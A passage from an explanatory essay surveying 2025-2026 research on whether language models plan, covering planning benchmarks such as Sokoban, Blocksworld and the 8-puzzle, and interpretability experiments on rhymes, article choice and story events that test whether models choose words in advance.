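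The domains where models lose are quite different from one another. In Miconic a lift takes passengers to their floors, and carrying them one at a time always works. But the biggest task has 470 passengers, so Gemini probably failed because the plans were so long. Sokoban is harder to solve by routine. The player can push boxes but can't pull them, so one careless move, such as pushing a box into a corner, can make the puzzle impossible. Gemini and GPT-5 each solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks, against 22 for Scorpion Maidu. All three planners did about twice as well as Gemini on Rovers, where several vehicles have to collect samples, take pictures and send back data.

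The planners also need far less computing power. They run on a single processor core and typically finish a task within seconds, while DeepSeek R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips. Gemini generated much longer reasoning when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

### Recognised puzzles and familiar recipes

Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it often identified the domain despite the random names. For example, it identified Sokoban from rules that described pushing objects around a grid. It consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. Its scores on the first four aren't a pure test of working from unfamiliar rules, because it can use what it learned about those domains in training.

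The other four domains, which Gemini didn't recognise, are a better test. Its total there fell from 141 solved tasks to 134, with 4 lost in Childsnack and 1 each in Miconic, Rovers and Spanner. In the domains it recognised, the total also fell by seven, from 104 to 97. If Gemini relied on recognising the domain to solve obfuscated tasks, we would expect a much bigger loss in the domains it didn't recognise.

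Google's public interface returns only a high-level summary of what Gemini writes before answering, as Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*. Gemini might therefore have recognised Spanner or Rovers without the summary mentioning it.

The reasoning also contained strategies for particular domains. In Blocksworld, Gemini often began by putting every block on the table. A model can therefore produce a valid plan hundreds of steps long for a new problem by following a procedure it has already learned. The model still has to work out which block comes next, so it isn't retrieving a whole plan, but it doesn't have to choose between possible futures.

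Plan length gives a way to tell a recipe from a search for the best plan, because a recipe often wastes actions. Bohnet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested only Gemini 3 Pro, on Blocksworld problems where they could calculate the shortest solution. In most of these, each tower contained at most one "goal block" that had to end up in the new tower. If d(b) is the number of blocks sitting on goal block b, and k is the number of goal blocks, the shortest plan takes

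C = Σ 2d(b) + 2(k − 1)

actions. Each block in the way costs two actions, to lift it off and put it down, and each goal block after the first costs two more, to pick it up and stack it. In one of their problems, the model had to put block b3, which was under seven others, on block b16, which was under three. That takes 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 actions.

Gemini solved some problems of this kind optimally with more than 100 goal blocks. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that it tracks the optimum with near-perfect precision, but some of their figures are hard to reconcile with this. In the series with increasing numbers of goal blocks, about 58 percent of Gemini's plans were valid, but it solved only 21 percent of the problems optimally. If both figures refer to the same set, nearly two thirds of the valid plans were longer than necessary. They also say that Gemini outperformed LAMA, a classical planner,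 which failed beyond about 25 goal blocks. But they gave LAMA only 60 seconds per problem, which makes the comparison weak.

Bohnet and colleagues also put two goal blocks in each tower, so that clearing one could affect the other. Gemini's plans were valid about as often as before, but it solved only 10 percent of the problems optimally, and its valid plans were typically 25 to 35 percent longer than necessary. We would expect this from a model that has a good routine for independent towers and keeps using something like it when the towers interact. The length of its reasoning also fits this explanation, because Gemini wrote about 47 tokens per step of the shortest plan, however long the plan was, whereas a search through alternatives would usually grow much faster than the plan. Bohnet and colleagues take this steady rate as evidence that the model simulates the problem one step at a time.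 They didn't test Gemini 3.1 Pro or models from other companies.

### Errors that build up over long plans

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) found failures on problems that look much easier. It reduced Sokoban to a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between. The player only has to walk to the box and push it to the goal. The study tested DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and the open model GPT-oss 120B on corridors between 5 and 100 squares long, in four orientations. All three did reasonably well on short corridors, got steadily worse once the solution needed more than about 25 moves, and failed completely on long corridors.

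A corridor offers no choices, so the puzzle tests counting more than planning. Monti and colleagues also mostly blame counting. If a model miscounts at each square with probability p, it gets through a corridor of length ℓ without a mistake with probability (1 − p)^ℓ. With p = 0.02, that is about 60 percent for 25 squares and 13 percent for 100. The researchers then had GPT-5-mini describe the corridor in PDDL and passed the description to a classical planner, which can't make an illegal move. Accuracy improved only modestly, because the model's description often got the corridor's length wrong.

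In the first version of the paper, Monti and colleagues called the result evidence of a "fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity". In the published version, they attribute it to accumulating errors that the model can't recover from, which fits the experiment better. Their test capped each answer at 32,768 tokens, and models often hit the cap on long corridors because they repeated the same line of reasoning. They didn't test full-size GPT-5 or any Gemini 3 model.

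The same question about length caused a public dispute in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. On each puzzle, accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models also wrote less reasoning, even though they had tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

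Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he later said had begun as a joke and contained mistakes. Two of his objections still deserve an answer. First, in River Crossing, pairs of characters have to cross a river in a small boat. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, but the Apple team counted the models' failure to find one as a failure of reasoning. Second, fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, more than a model could list within its limit, but models that couldn't list the moves could still write a short program that generates them.

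The first objection is correct. The second explains the failures on the largest towers but not on the smaller ones. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, which at roughly ten tokens each would fit easily into the 64,000 tokens available, yet the models were already failing at that size. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated parts of the experiment in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* and found that models still failed at around eight disks, but solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs once every problem had a solution. Writing the program shows that a model knows the procedure, but not that it can carry it out for a thousand steps without a mistake.

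Later results make a general ceiling on length unlikely. Monti and colleagues looked for the drop in reasoning that the Apple team had reported, but the models they tested wrote more as the corridors got longer. Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for the lift problem, longer than the solution to a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. The lift problem is a different puzzle, though, and other models and settings may still fail early.

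### Boards where each move needs choosing

The 8-puzzle is short but offers more choice of moves than a corridor. It has eight numbered tiles and one empty space on a three-by-three board, and the player slides tiles into the space to put the numbers in order. There are 181,440 solvable positions, and each can be solved in 31 moves or fewer. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested four models without tools on 50 random positions: GPT-5-Thinking, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the small, older Llama 3.1 8B.

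GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 15 of the 50 sliding-tile puzzles when the prompt showed it how to search and 4 when the prompt only explained the rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one and Llama solved none. Their most common mistake was sliding a tile that wasn't next to the empty space, which means they were no longer tracking the board correctly.

This result is strange next to the competition tasks, where GPT-5 solved all 45 Spanner problems. The reason may be that Spanner has an obvious routine, while in the 8-puzzle moving one tile into place usually disturbs others. Length doesn't explain the difference. The tests also differ in that Schepanowski and Ling allowed at most 64,000 tokens and half an hour per answer, and used only 50 puzzles.

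Giving the models another chance helped. When an attempt failed, the researchers returned to the last legal position, told the model what had gone wrong and how many moves the shortest solution needed, and let it try up to three more times. GPT-5-Thinking then solved 34 of the 50. Its successful runs took 24 minutes and about 75,000 tokens on average, and used 49 moves where 21 would have been enough.

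In the last experiment, the program listed the legal moves and the model only had to pick one. The program made the move, showed the new board and asked again, up to 50 times. No model solved a single puzzle. Every GPT-5-Thinking trial ended because the model returned to an earlier position. Schepanowski and Ling take this as evidence that the models can't plan even when they don't have to keep track of the board. I think that reading is too strong, because the setup also took something away from the models.

 

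Each request contained only the current board, the legal moves and the previous move, so a model that had worked out a full solution had to start again on the next request. Two good solutions found separately can begin with moves that undo each other.

No one seems to have rerun this study with models from 2026. In *Limits of Spatial Reasoning Using LLMs*, Ithivatana and Bennett (2026) tested some newer models on related tasks, such as finding a shortest route or pushing pallets into place in a set order. They ran most of their experiments on GPT-5-mini and a smaller set of planning problems on ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok Expert. The models followed instructions accurately over short and medium distances but did much worse when they had to plan the route. Even the stronger models still had difficulty pushing objects in order.

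### Knowing what can and can't happen

A validator checks only the finished plan. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2026) instead tests the separate judgements that go into planning, using eight kinds of question. Some concern a single step, such as which actions are possible now or what an action would change. Others concern everything that could happen later. A reachability question asks whether a fact can ever become true. A landmark question asks for a fact that must become true at some point in every successful plan. If block C starts on block A, and A must end up on B, then "A is clear" is a landmark, because the hand can't lift A until C is off it.

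All but a few models scored below 65 percent on these tasks, including the reasoning models. Kokel and colleagues also report that models couldn't even reliably list the actions possible in a given state.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tried the same questions on newer models, though only small open ones: six Qwen models, three of Google's Gemma 4 models and two of IBM's Granite models, with at most 27 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether planning is a single ability. They compared statistical models of the 1,040 questions and found that two abilities explained the pattern of right and wrong answers better than one. In the version that fitted best, the probability of a right answer is

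p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are how much of each the question demands, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Because the two parts multiply, strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 90 percent chance on the first part and 20 percent on the second answers correctly 18 percent of the time, and perfecting the first part would only raise this to 20.

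The first ability mattered most for questions about single steps and for checking plans, and it improved with bigger models and written reasoning. The second mattered most for reachability and landmarks, and hardly improved with either. Instructing the models to keep files of visited states and dead ends, as a search program would, didn't help much. If this is right, these models are getting better at working out what an action does without getting much better at judging which futures are possible. But Huang and colleagues didn't test any model nearly as strong as Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the second ability may improve at a larger scale.

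Recognising that a problem has no solution takes the same kind of judgement. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 problems, ten of them unsolvable, from familiar domains and two new ones about hospital beds and computer servers. In one unsolvable problem, the only truck in the destination city was missing. The instructions explained how to declare a task unsolvable, but the models did so in only 32 of 360 attempts at the unsolvable problems, or 8.9 percent. They wrongly declared solvable problems unsolvable in just 1 of 1,440 attempts.

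This study appeared in October 2026, but its models are much older. The researchers chose GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to test prompting methods designed for models without trained reasoning. The result therefore doesn't show how current systems handle impossible goals. Corrêa and colleagues used only solvable tasks, so o1-preview's 27 percent, from 2024, remains the main figure for a reasoning model on impossible goals.

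### Tasks where the system can see what happened

Many of the most impressive recent results come from a different kind of test, in which the system acts, sees what happened and acts again. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, mostly gives AI systems software tasks on a computer where they can run commands and read error messages. It reports a "50 percent time horizon", the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. This was about four minutes for GPT-4. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts it at at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

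ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the aim by trial and error. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 percent. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software. The same model scored 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context. A model's score can therefore depend heavily on the software around it.

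Success on these tasks is evidence that a system can reach a goal, but it may not have known the way when it started. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a system gets each one right with probability 0.99. If it has to write the whole plan in advance, any mistake ruins the plan, so it succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If it can see each mistake and has one chance to correct it, the probability of getting past a step rises to 0.9999 and the probability of finishing to about 99 percent, even though the system is no better at looking ahead.

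Feedback helps only if the system uses it and can recover from mistakes. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also had their models act step by step, in a setting where one impossible action ended the attempt. The models could check the current state at any time, and could have written a full plan before acting, but the best result fell from 77.5 percent of solvable tasks with a plan written in advance to 40 percent when acting step by step. The models checked the state before only 7.3 percent of their actions. Again, these were older models without trained reasoning.

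Someone asking for advice usually wants a plan in advance. If the landlord ignores the tenant's letter, she can tell the model a week later, and it can suggest something else. But she can't unsend a letter in which she admitted to damaging the carpet, so the model has to identify that kind of problem before she acts.

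## Experiments on words chosen in advance, from rhyme to short answers

A validator can check a finished plan, but researchers have to look inside the network to find out what it had chosen before it wrote the first step. Most have started with something much simpler than a plan, such as a rhyming couplet. The second line has to end in a certain sound, which the writer knows before starting the line. A language model could write the line without using the rhyme until the last word, then choose a word that fits. Or it could choose the last word first and write a line that leads up to it, which would be latent planning.

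### The carrot and the rabbit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote the second, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers at Anthropic expected the model to improvise, reaching "rabbit" only at the last moment, when the rhyme and the subject of the poem together made that word likely.

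They described the network's activity in terms of features, which are patterns of activity that tend to appear with one recognisable thing, such as the word "rabbit" or the sound "-it". To find them, the team trained a second network, with 30 million features, to imitate the parts of Claude that are hardest to read. They could then diagram which features had strengthened which others as the model produced a given word. Such a diagram can show that the researchers' expectations were wrong, unlike a probe, which detects only what they train it to detect. But the imitation is imperfect, so the team treated each diagram as a hypothesis and tested it by intervening in Claude itself.

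The diagram for "rabbit" led back to the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for rhyming words, including "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then made "rabbit" more likely at the end of the line, seven words later.

They also affected the words in between. When the team traced the word "like", they found that the "rabbit" features had strengthened features for comparisons, which are usually active just before phrases such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" made Claude write a line ending in "habit" instead, with no comparison in it. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) quotes the line as "His hunger was a powerful habit".

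The team also tested whether strengthening a word's features anywhere in the text makes the model more likely to say that word. They suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and injected features for "green", taken from another poem, at one position after another. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break.

They then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. Neither word rhymed with most of the first lines, so Claude would rarely have chosen it otherwise. Without injection, Claude followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with a line ending in "night". With "rabbit" injected, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. "Green" fits less well in another poem, where Claude followed "There once was a bot named Claude"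 with "who tried to be helpful and green", and little in the line leads up to the last word. Both count as successes because the 70 percent figure measures only whether the line ended with the injected word.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. Their method may have missed them in the other poems, or Claude 3.5 Haiku may not always plan. They also say their diagrams gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these. So the experiment shows convincingly that the model can choose a word in advance and write a line that leads to it, but not how often it does so in ordinary text.

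"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes Claude as considering several possibilities, because "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break. This is closer to a choice than having only one word active would be. But the paper doesn't show that the network worked out what kind of line each word would need and preferred "rabbit" for that reason. Both words rhyme with "grab it", and the mention of a carrot in the first line may have been enough to favour "rabbit". Chess provides better evidence on whether a network compares possible futures, because researchers can say exactly what each move leads to.

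### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned the rabbit experiment into a definition. (Emmanuel Ameisen also worked on the Claude study.) Suppose the network has read n tokens and will later produce some word t, with at least one other token in between. It is engaging in latent planning if it has an internal representation of t that meets two conditions:

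1. Forward planning: the representation causes the network to produce t later on.
2. Backward planning: the representation also causes the network to produce earlier words that make t fit.

Many earlier studies had tested only whether a probe could read a future word from the network's activity, which is weaker than either condition. For example, a program that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on only ever adds two to the last number, yet a probe could predict its output many steps ahead.

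The first condition is still not enough. Once a network has read "The capital of Texas" in the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may already represent Austin, and erasing that representation may stop it from saying "Austin" two words later. In that case, the representation causes the later word. But anyone could predict the next word, "is", without knowing the capital of Texas. The network has only retrieved a fact slightly early, and the fact has not affected the wording before "Austin". Under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, this would be planning only if the representation of Austin had helped to produce "is".

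The rabbit meets both conditions, because suppressing it changed "like a starving" as well as the last word.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Choosing between "a" and "an" is a small planning problem, because the right choice depends on how the next word begins. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models, an open family from Alibaba, a solved example about a biologist, followed by a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct continuation is "an accountant", and "an" is correct only because "accountant" comes next.

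The researchers used 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, 353 of which needed "a" and 105 "an". A model that always wrote "a" would score 77 percent, so they reported the two articles separately. All the models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), did well on "a", but the two smallest wrote "a" every time. Accuracy on "an" improved steadily with size, and only the 14-billion-parameter model exceeded 80 percent.

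A second task uses prompts like "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the next word should be "is" because the answer is one. Some smaller models could do the subtraction but couldn't use the result to choose the verb that comes before it, so they produced sentences like "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen drew the same kind of diagram as the Claude team. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", before the article. These features activated others for starting to say "accountant", which in turn activated features for saying "an". Where a model had correctly chosen "an", the researchers set its features for the planned word to zero, and it did worse. Where a model had failed, they multiplied those features by five, and it did much better on the sentences that needed "an". Multiplying random features didn't help. Neither intervention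 made much difference on sentences that needed "a", presumably because the models write "a" by default.

There are simpler explanations for this. The features for "accountant" might be linked directly to "an", without an intermediate step, because the two words often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by boosting the features while holding the rest of the network's features fixed. Most of the benefit of boosting disappeared, so the intermediate step matters. The network may also treat "an accountant" as one long word, in which case it doesn't have to choose a later word in advance. Hanna and Ameisen answer that the same mechanism appears in "there is 1 dog left", where "is 1 dog left" is much harder to see as a single unit. A Spanish version of the task, with "el" and "la", worked less well.

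The noun is only one word ahead, but the experiment suggests how a network trained to predict the next token could learn to plan. Guessing the noun helps the network predict whether a person wrote "a" or "an", so training it to predict the article better also rewards computing the noun early.

### Rhymes that arrive late in the line

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same thing over a longer distance, using 985 first lines of couplets that a larger Qwen-3 model had written. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60 percent of them with a true rhyme, or about 80 percent when matching vowels also counted.

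Its diagrams looked different from Claude's. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid", but the diagrams showed little sign of a plan when it began that second line. When most of the line was written, features that signal the approaching end of a line of verse became active, and the network retrieved the "-ayed" sound from the end of the first line.

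To test for forward planning, the researchers weakened the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and strengthened the features for a different sound. The 14-billion-parameter model then ended its line with the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. This result is reasonably good, since the model rhymes only 60 percent of the time without interference, and it meets the first condition.

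The second condition is harder to test, because most half-finished lines could lead to many words. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from each altered line and from its original. They then kept steering the model towards the new rhyme and tested which beginning made it easier to reach. If the model had written the altered line in order to reach the new rhyme, the altered beginning should have worked better. The two worked about equally well, so the changes that steering had made to the wording didn't help with the rhyme.

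The larger models did slightly better on these tests than the smaller ones, and a few of the couplets more closely resembled the rabbit example. In these, features for a particular word were active before a short set phrase, such as "night" before "in the night". The researchers used such features to steer the models in ordinary children's stories. The models sometimes wrote a whole phrase leading to the target word, the larger ones more often, but few outputs were coherent and contained both the target word and a phrase that prepared for it.

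Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning more than one token ahead is rare in these models. They suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage it, because the text supplies the correct token at each step, whatever the network predicted. If a network wrongly favours "a", it still receives "an" as input before it has to predict "accountant", so the mistake affects only one prediction. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own words, including any mistakes. Hanna and Ameisen think this may encourage planning more, which would matter for reasoning models, but they didn't test the idea.

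### Steering rhymes and answers in 23 models

Finding features takes a great deal of computing, which is why the first study covered one model and the second one family. Maar and colleagues used something simpler. They collected first lines that end in one rhyme, such as "-ing", and others that end in another, such as "-ight". They recorded the network's activity h at the end of each line, took the average for each group, and computed the difference:

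v = 1.5 × (average h for "-ight" − average h for "-ing")

They then gave Gemma 2 9B a new line ending in "-ing", added v to its activity at a single token, and let it write the next line. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", the model had favoured "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but with v added it favoured "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

They did this for ten rhymes in 23 open models from Google, Alibaba and Meta, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In all but two of the models, the steered rhyme appeared about as often as the model's ordinary rhymes. Those two were among the weakest at rhyming.

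To test for backward planning, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. Without the first line, the model has no sign that it is completing a rhyme. If it still supplies a word with the right sound more often than chance, the rest of the second line must make such a word more likely. For example, "Soaring above bathed in a golden" points fairly strongly to "light". All the models beat chance on this test, and lines written under steering led to the new rhyme almost as well as ordinary lines led to the old one. Bigger models and models further trained to follow instructions did better.

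The same study also steered answers to questions, which is the closest any of these experiments comes to advice. The researchers wrote 500 questions that called for one of 20 nouns, some taking "a" and others "an". They built a vector for each pair of nouns in the same way and added it at the end of the question. If a model was going to answer "an elephant" and already represents that answer at this point, adding the difference between "whale" and "elephant" should make it answer "a whale", changing the article before the noun appears.

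That is roughly what happened. In all 23 models, steering made the target noun more common in the answers and shifted the choice of article in the expected direction. In the main result the shift was from "an" to "a", which is the easier direction because "a" is the models' default and a disrupted network might fall back on it. But disruption wouldn't explain why the target noun then appeared. In a small additional experiment with harder questions, steering the strongest model, Gemma 3 27B, also affected whether the verb was singular or plural, which is some evidence that the model prepared an answer several tokens ahead.

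If the tenant asks whom she should contact about her deposit, one model might answer "a solicitor" and another "an ombudsman". These results suggest that the second model had probably chosen "ombudsman" before it wrote "an", but they don't show why. The model may have recalled that people in her position usually write to an ombudsman, without considering a solicitor or predicting what either would do for her.

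Maar and colleagues also traced how the rhyme influences later words in Gemma 2 9B. Two attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, accounted for 59 to 93 percent of the steering effect in four examples. The same heads contributed little when the model answered questions. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found different mechanisms for articles and couplets. These results suggest that the models have learned several separate mechanisms for preparing later words rather than one general planner.

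### Where the rhyme is when the second line begins

In the Claude experiment, the information about the coming word was at the line break. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether this was also true of 14 models from the Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

First they trained probes to predict the coming rhyme word from the activity at the line break. The probes worked well, particularly in larger models. On ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the rhyme information wasn't something any activity would contain.

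Then they tested whether the models used it. They took pairs of lines that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". While a model was continuing the first line, they replaced part of its activity with activity from the second. If the replaced part carried the rhyme, the couplet should now rhyme with "fear". In one successful case, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear". The table gives the percentage of couplets that switched to the other rhyme when they replaced the activity at all layers.

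| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3 70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the line break. Around its 30th layer, this information moved there from the last word of the first line, mostly through five attention heads, and the later words then drew on it there. The other 13 models relied on the last word throughout. A probe could still detect the rhyme at their line breaks, but changing it there had almost no effect.

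The line break comes right after the rhyme word, so in these models it may only hold traces of that word. Ma and Rui tested only five pairs of lines, with 20 completions per pair, and presented the work at a workshop. But the gap between 67 percent and the other figures in that column is too large for the small sample to explain.

### Which of these results conflict

Maar and colleagues call this kind of planning "universal", while Ma and Rui found that only one model out of 14 depends on the line break. Their measurements agree, but the two teams differ on what to count as planning. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B, and Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma 2.

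Neither criterion is quite right. Changing the activity at the rhyme word can't by itself tell planning from improvisation, because if the network's activity indicates that the first line ended in "fear", even a model that looks for a rhyme only at the last moment will find one for "fear". Maar and colleagues' case therefore depends on their test with the first line removed. Requiring the information to be at the line break is too strict, because a network can look back at the rhyme word at any point and so take the rhyme into account throughout the second line without ever copying it. Ma and Rui also measured only the final rhyme, and their prompts already supplied the first few words of the second line, so even for Gemma-3-27B they established forward planning but not backward planning.

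The results on Qwen-3 are harder to reconcile. Maar and colleagues report backward planning in these models, while Hanna and Ameisen report very little, but their tests set different standards. Maar and colleagues tested whether a line leads to its rhyme more often than chance, and a single well-chosen adjective before the last word may be enough for that. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether an altered line leads to the new rhyme better than the original line would have. They were also still steering the model when it chose the last word, which could push it to the new rhyme whichever beginning it was given and hide a small difference between the two.

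The interventions also differed. Hanna and Ameisen changed only the features their software had identified as rhyme features, and they say it missed many, while Maar and colleagues shifted the whole pattern of activity. Both sets of results would make sense if the Qwen-3 models prepare for a rhyme over the last two or three words, which would also fit the features for "night" that appeared just before "in the night". That would still be much less planning than Claude did in the rabbit example.

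The papers also differ over model size. Maar and colleagues find signs of planning in models with a billion parameters, whereas Hanna and Ameisen say that only the 14-billion-parameter model chose articles reliably. A small shift in how often a model writes "an" is much easier to produce than a model that gets "an" right four times out of five. Hanna and Ameisen also found weak but working planning features in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models.

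It is unclear how much Claude differs from the other models. Its features at the line break represented particular words, while those in Qwen-3's diagrams mostly represented sounds. Claude may plan further ahead, but it is a closed model, so nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment, and the published couplets were ones where the method worked. All of these models are far weaker than the leading systems of October 2026. Planning increased with model size in both studies that compared it across models, so stronger systems may well plan more, though this is an extrapolation.

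### Paragraphs and story events

Rhymes and articles ("a" or "an") are convenient to study because the later word clearly constrains the earlier ones. An answer to the tenant might run to six paragraphs, with no final word that constrains the earlier text as clearly. A few researchers have tried to predict this kind of text from the network's internal activity before it is written, but they haven't strictly tested whether the network uses the information they found.

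In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the next paragraph from the network's activity at a paragraph break. They worked mainly with Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. In the first method, they copied the activity into a fresh run of the same model, whose prompt contained only a paragraph break, and had it generate text. In the second, they trained a linear map from the activity to a numerical summary that a separate program could turn into text. They scored the results by similarity to the real paragraph. The first method scored 0.43 and the second 0.55, compared with 0.20 for a model given no information and 0.50 for one given the paragraph's first five tokens. The original model scored 0.82 when it regenerated the paragraph with the full context.

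The activity therefore gave about as much information as five tokens of the coming paragraph would, mostly about its general subject. The researchers recovered outlines of whole documents less accurately. In Gemma 2 9B, the next topic was barely detectable before the paragraph break and became clear only at the break, which suggests that the model turns to a new subject when it gets there. The prompts for the main dataset also listed topics to cover, so some of the recovered information may have come from those instructions. The researchers define planning as the presence of readable information about later text and leave open how far the model depends on it.

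Zhichen Dong and colleagues (2025) claimed more broadly that a model's internal activity at the prompt predicts properties of the whole answer, such as its length, the number of reasoning steps, or which character the model will choose for a story. Hanna and Ameisen object that Dong and colleagues equated successful probing with planning. An answer's length may be predictable from the question alone. A request for a haiku will get a short reply, so a probe could predict the length by recognising the request, without detecting a plan.

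Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, included a check for this. They had four open models write 500 stories each from the prompt "Write a long story". Another model marked the main events and classified each by whether it changed something within a character, between characters, or in the world around them. At the end of each event, the researchers used probes to predict the types of later events. In all four models, the probes beat a baseline that used only how common each type was, up to at least four events ahead.

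The researchers then trained the same kind of classifier on numerical summaries of the story so far, with no data from inside the models that wrote it. The probes were reliably more accurate than this text-only classifier only when predicting the next event. For later events, their accuracy could have come from information in the text. If two characters have just quarrelled, for example, a reader can guess that their relationship will change again, whether or not the author has decided how.

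Jung and colleagues also pushed the models in the direction that their probe associated with events between characters. In OLMo 3.1 32B, a fairly strong push raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and a push the other way lowered it by 24 points. In Gemma 4 31B, the model whose future events the probes had predicted best, pushes in either direction lowered the share and damaged the writing. Even the OLMo result is hard to interpret as planning, because the researchers applied the push at every token. It could have changed each event as the model wrote it, without altering any earlier decision.

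### A by-product of predicting the next word

Jung and colleagues draw on a distinction between pre-caching and breadcrumbs made by Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine (2024). In pre-caching, a network computes something now because it will be useful for later tokens. With breadcrumbs, the network computes only what helps with the next token, but the result may also be informative about later ones. For example, a model that has just written "You should send your landlord a formal" has to represent something about letters and legal disputes to continue with "letter". A probe might use the same activity to predict that the word "court" is likely to appear in the next sentence, even though the network has computed nothing specifically for that sentence.

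Breadcrumbs can explain most of the results that depend on probes alone, including those on distant story events and the rhyme information at Qwen3-32B's line break, which has almost no effect. They explain the rabbit result poorly, because removing the rabbit representation changed the words leading up to the last word as well as the last word itself.

In the phrase "an accountant", the article depends on the noun, so the network has to use "accountant" to predict "an". The noun therefore doesn't fit neatly into either category, a word saved for later or an accidental trace. Predicting the next word well here requires choosing the one after it, so an explanation in terms of next-word prediction doesn't always rule out planning.

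## Chess networks that look several moves ahead

The rabbit experiment couldn't show whether Claude had compared "rabbit" with "habit", partly because nobody can say exactly what each word would have led to. In chess, by contrast, "Which move should I play?" is a prescriptive question with a clear goal, winning. The rules determine which moves are possible and how each one changes the board, and a strong chess program can check the answer by working out what follows.

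Players can find good moves without looking ahead, though. An experienced player may attack two pieces at once with a knight because this usually wins something, without calculating any further.

### Playing with and without a search program

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an openly available chess program that combines a neural network with a search program. For any position, the network gives a probability for every legal move and an estimate of who will win. The search program uses these outputs to explore possible continuations with Monte Carlo tree search. It mostly explores moves that the network rates highly or that have led to good positions, then plays the move it visited most often. This is much like the loop in Karnofsky's pseudocode, except that Leela doesn't try every option.

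The network can also play alone. It reads the position, runs a single forward pass, and plays the move it gives the highest probability. No outside program generates future positions, so any lookahead has to happen within that pass.

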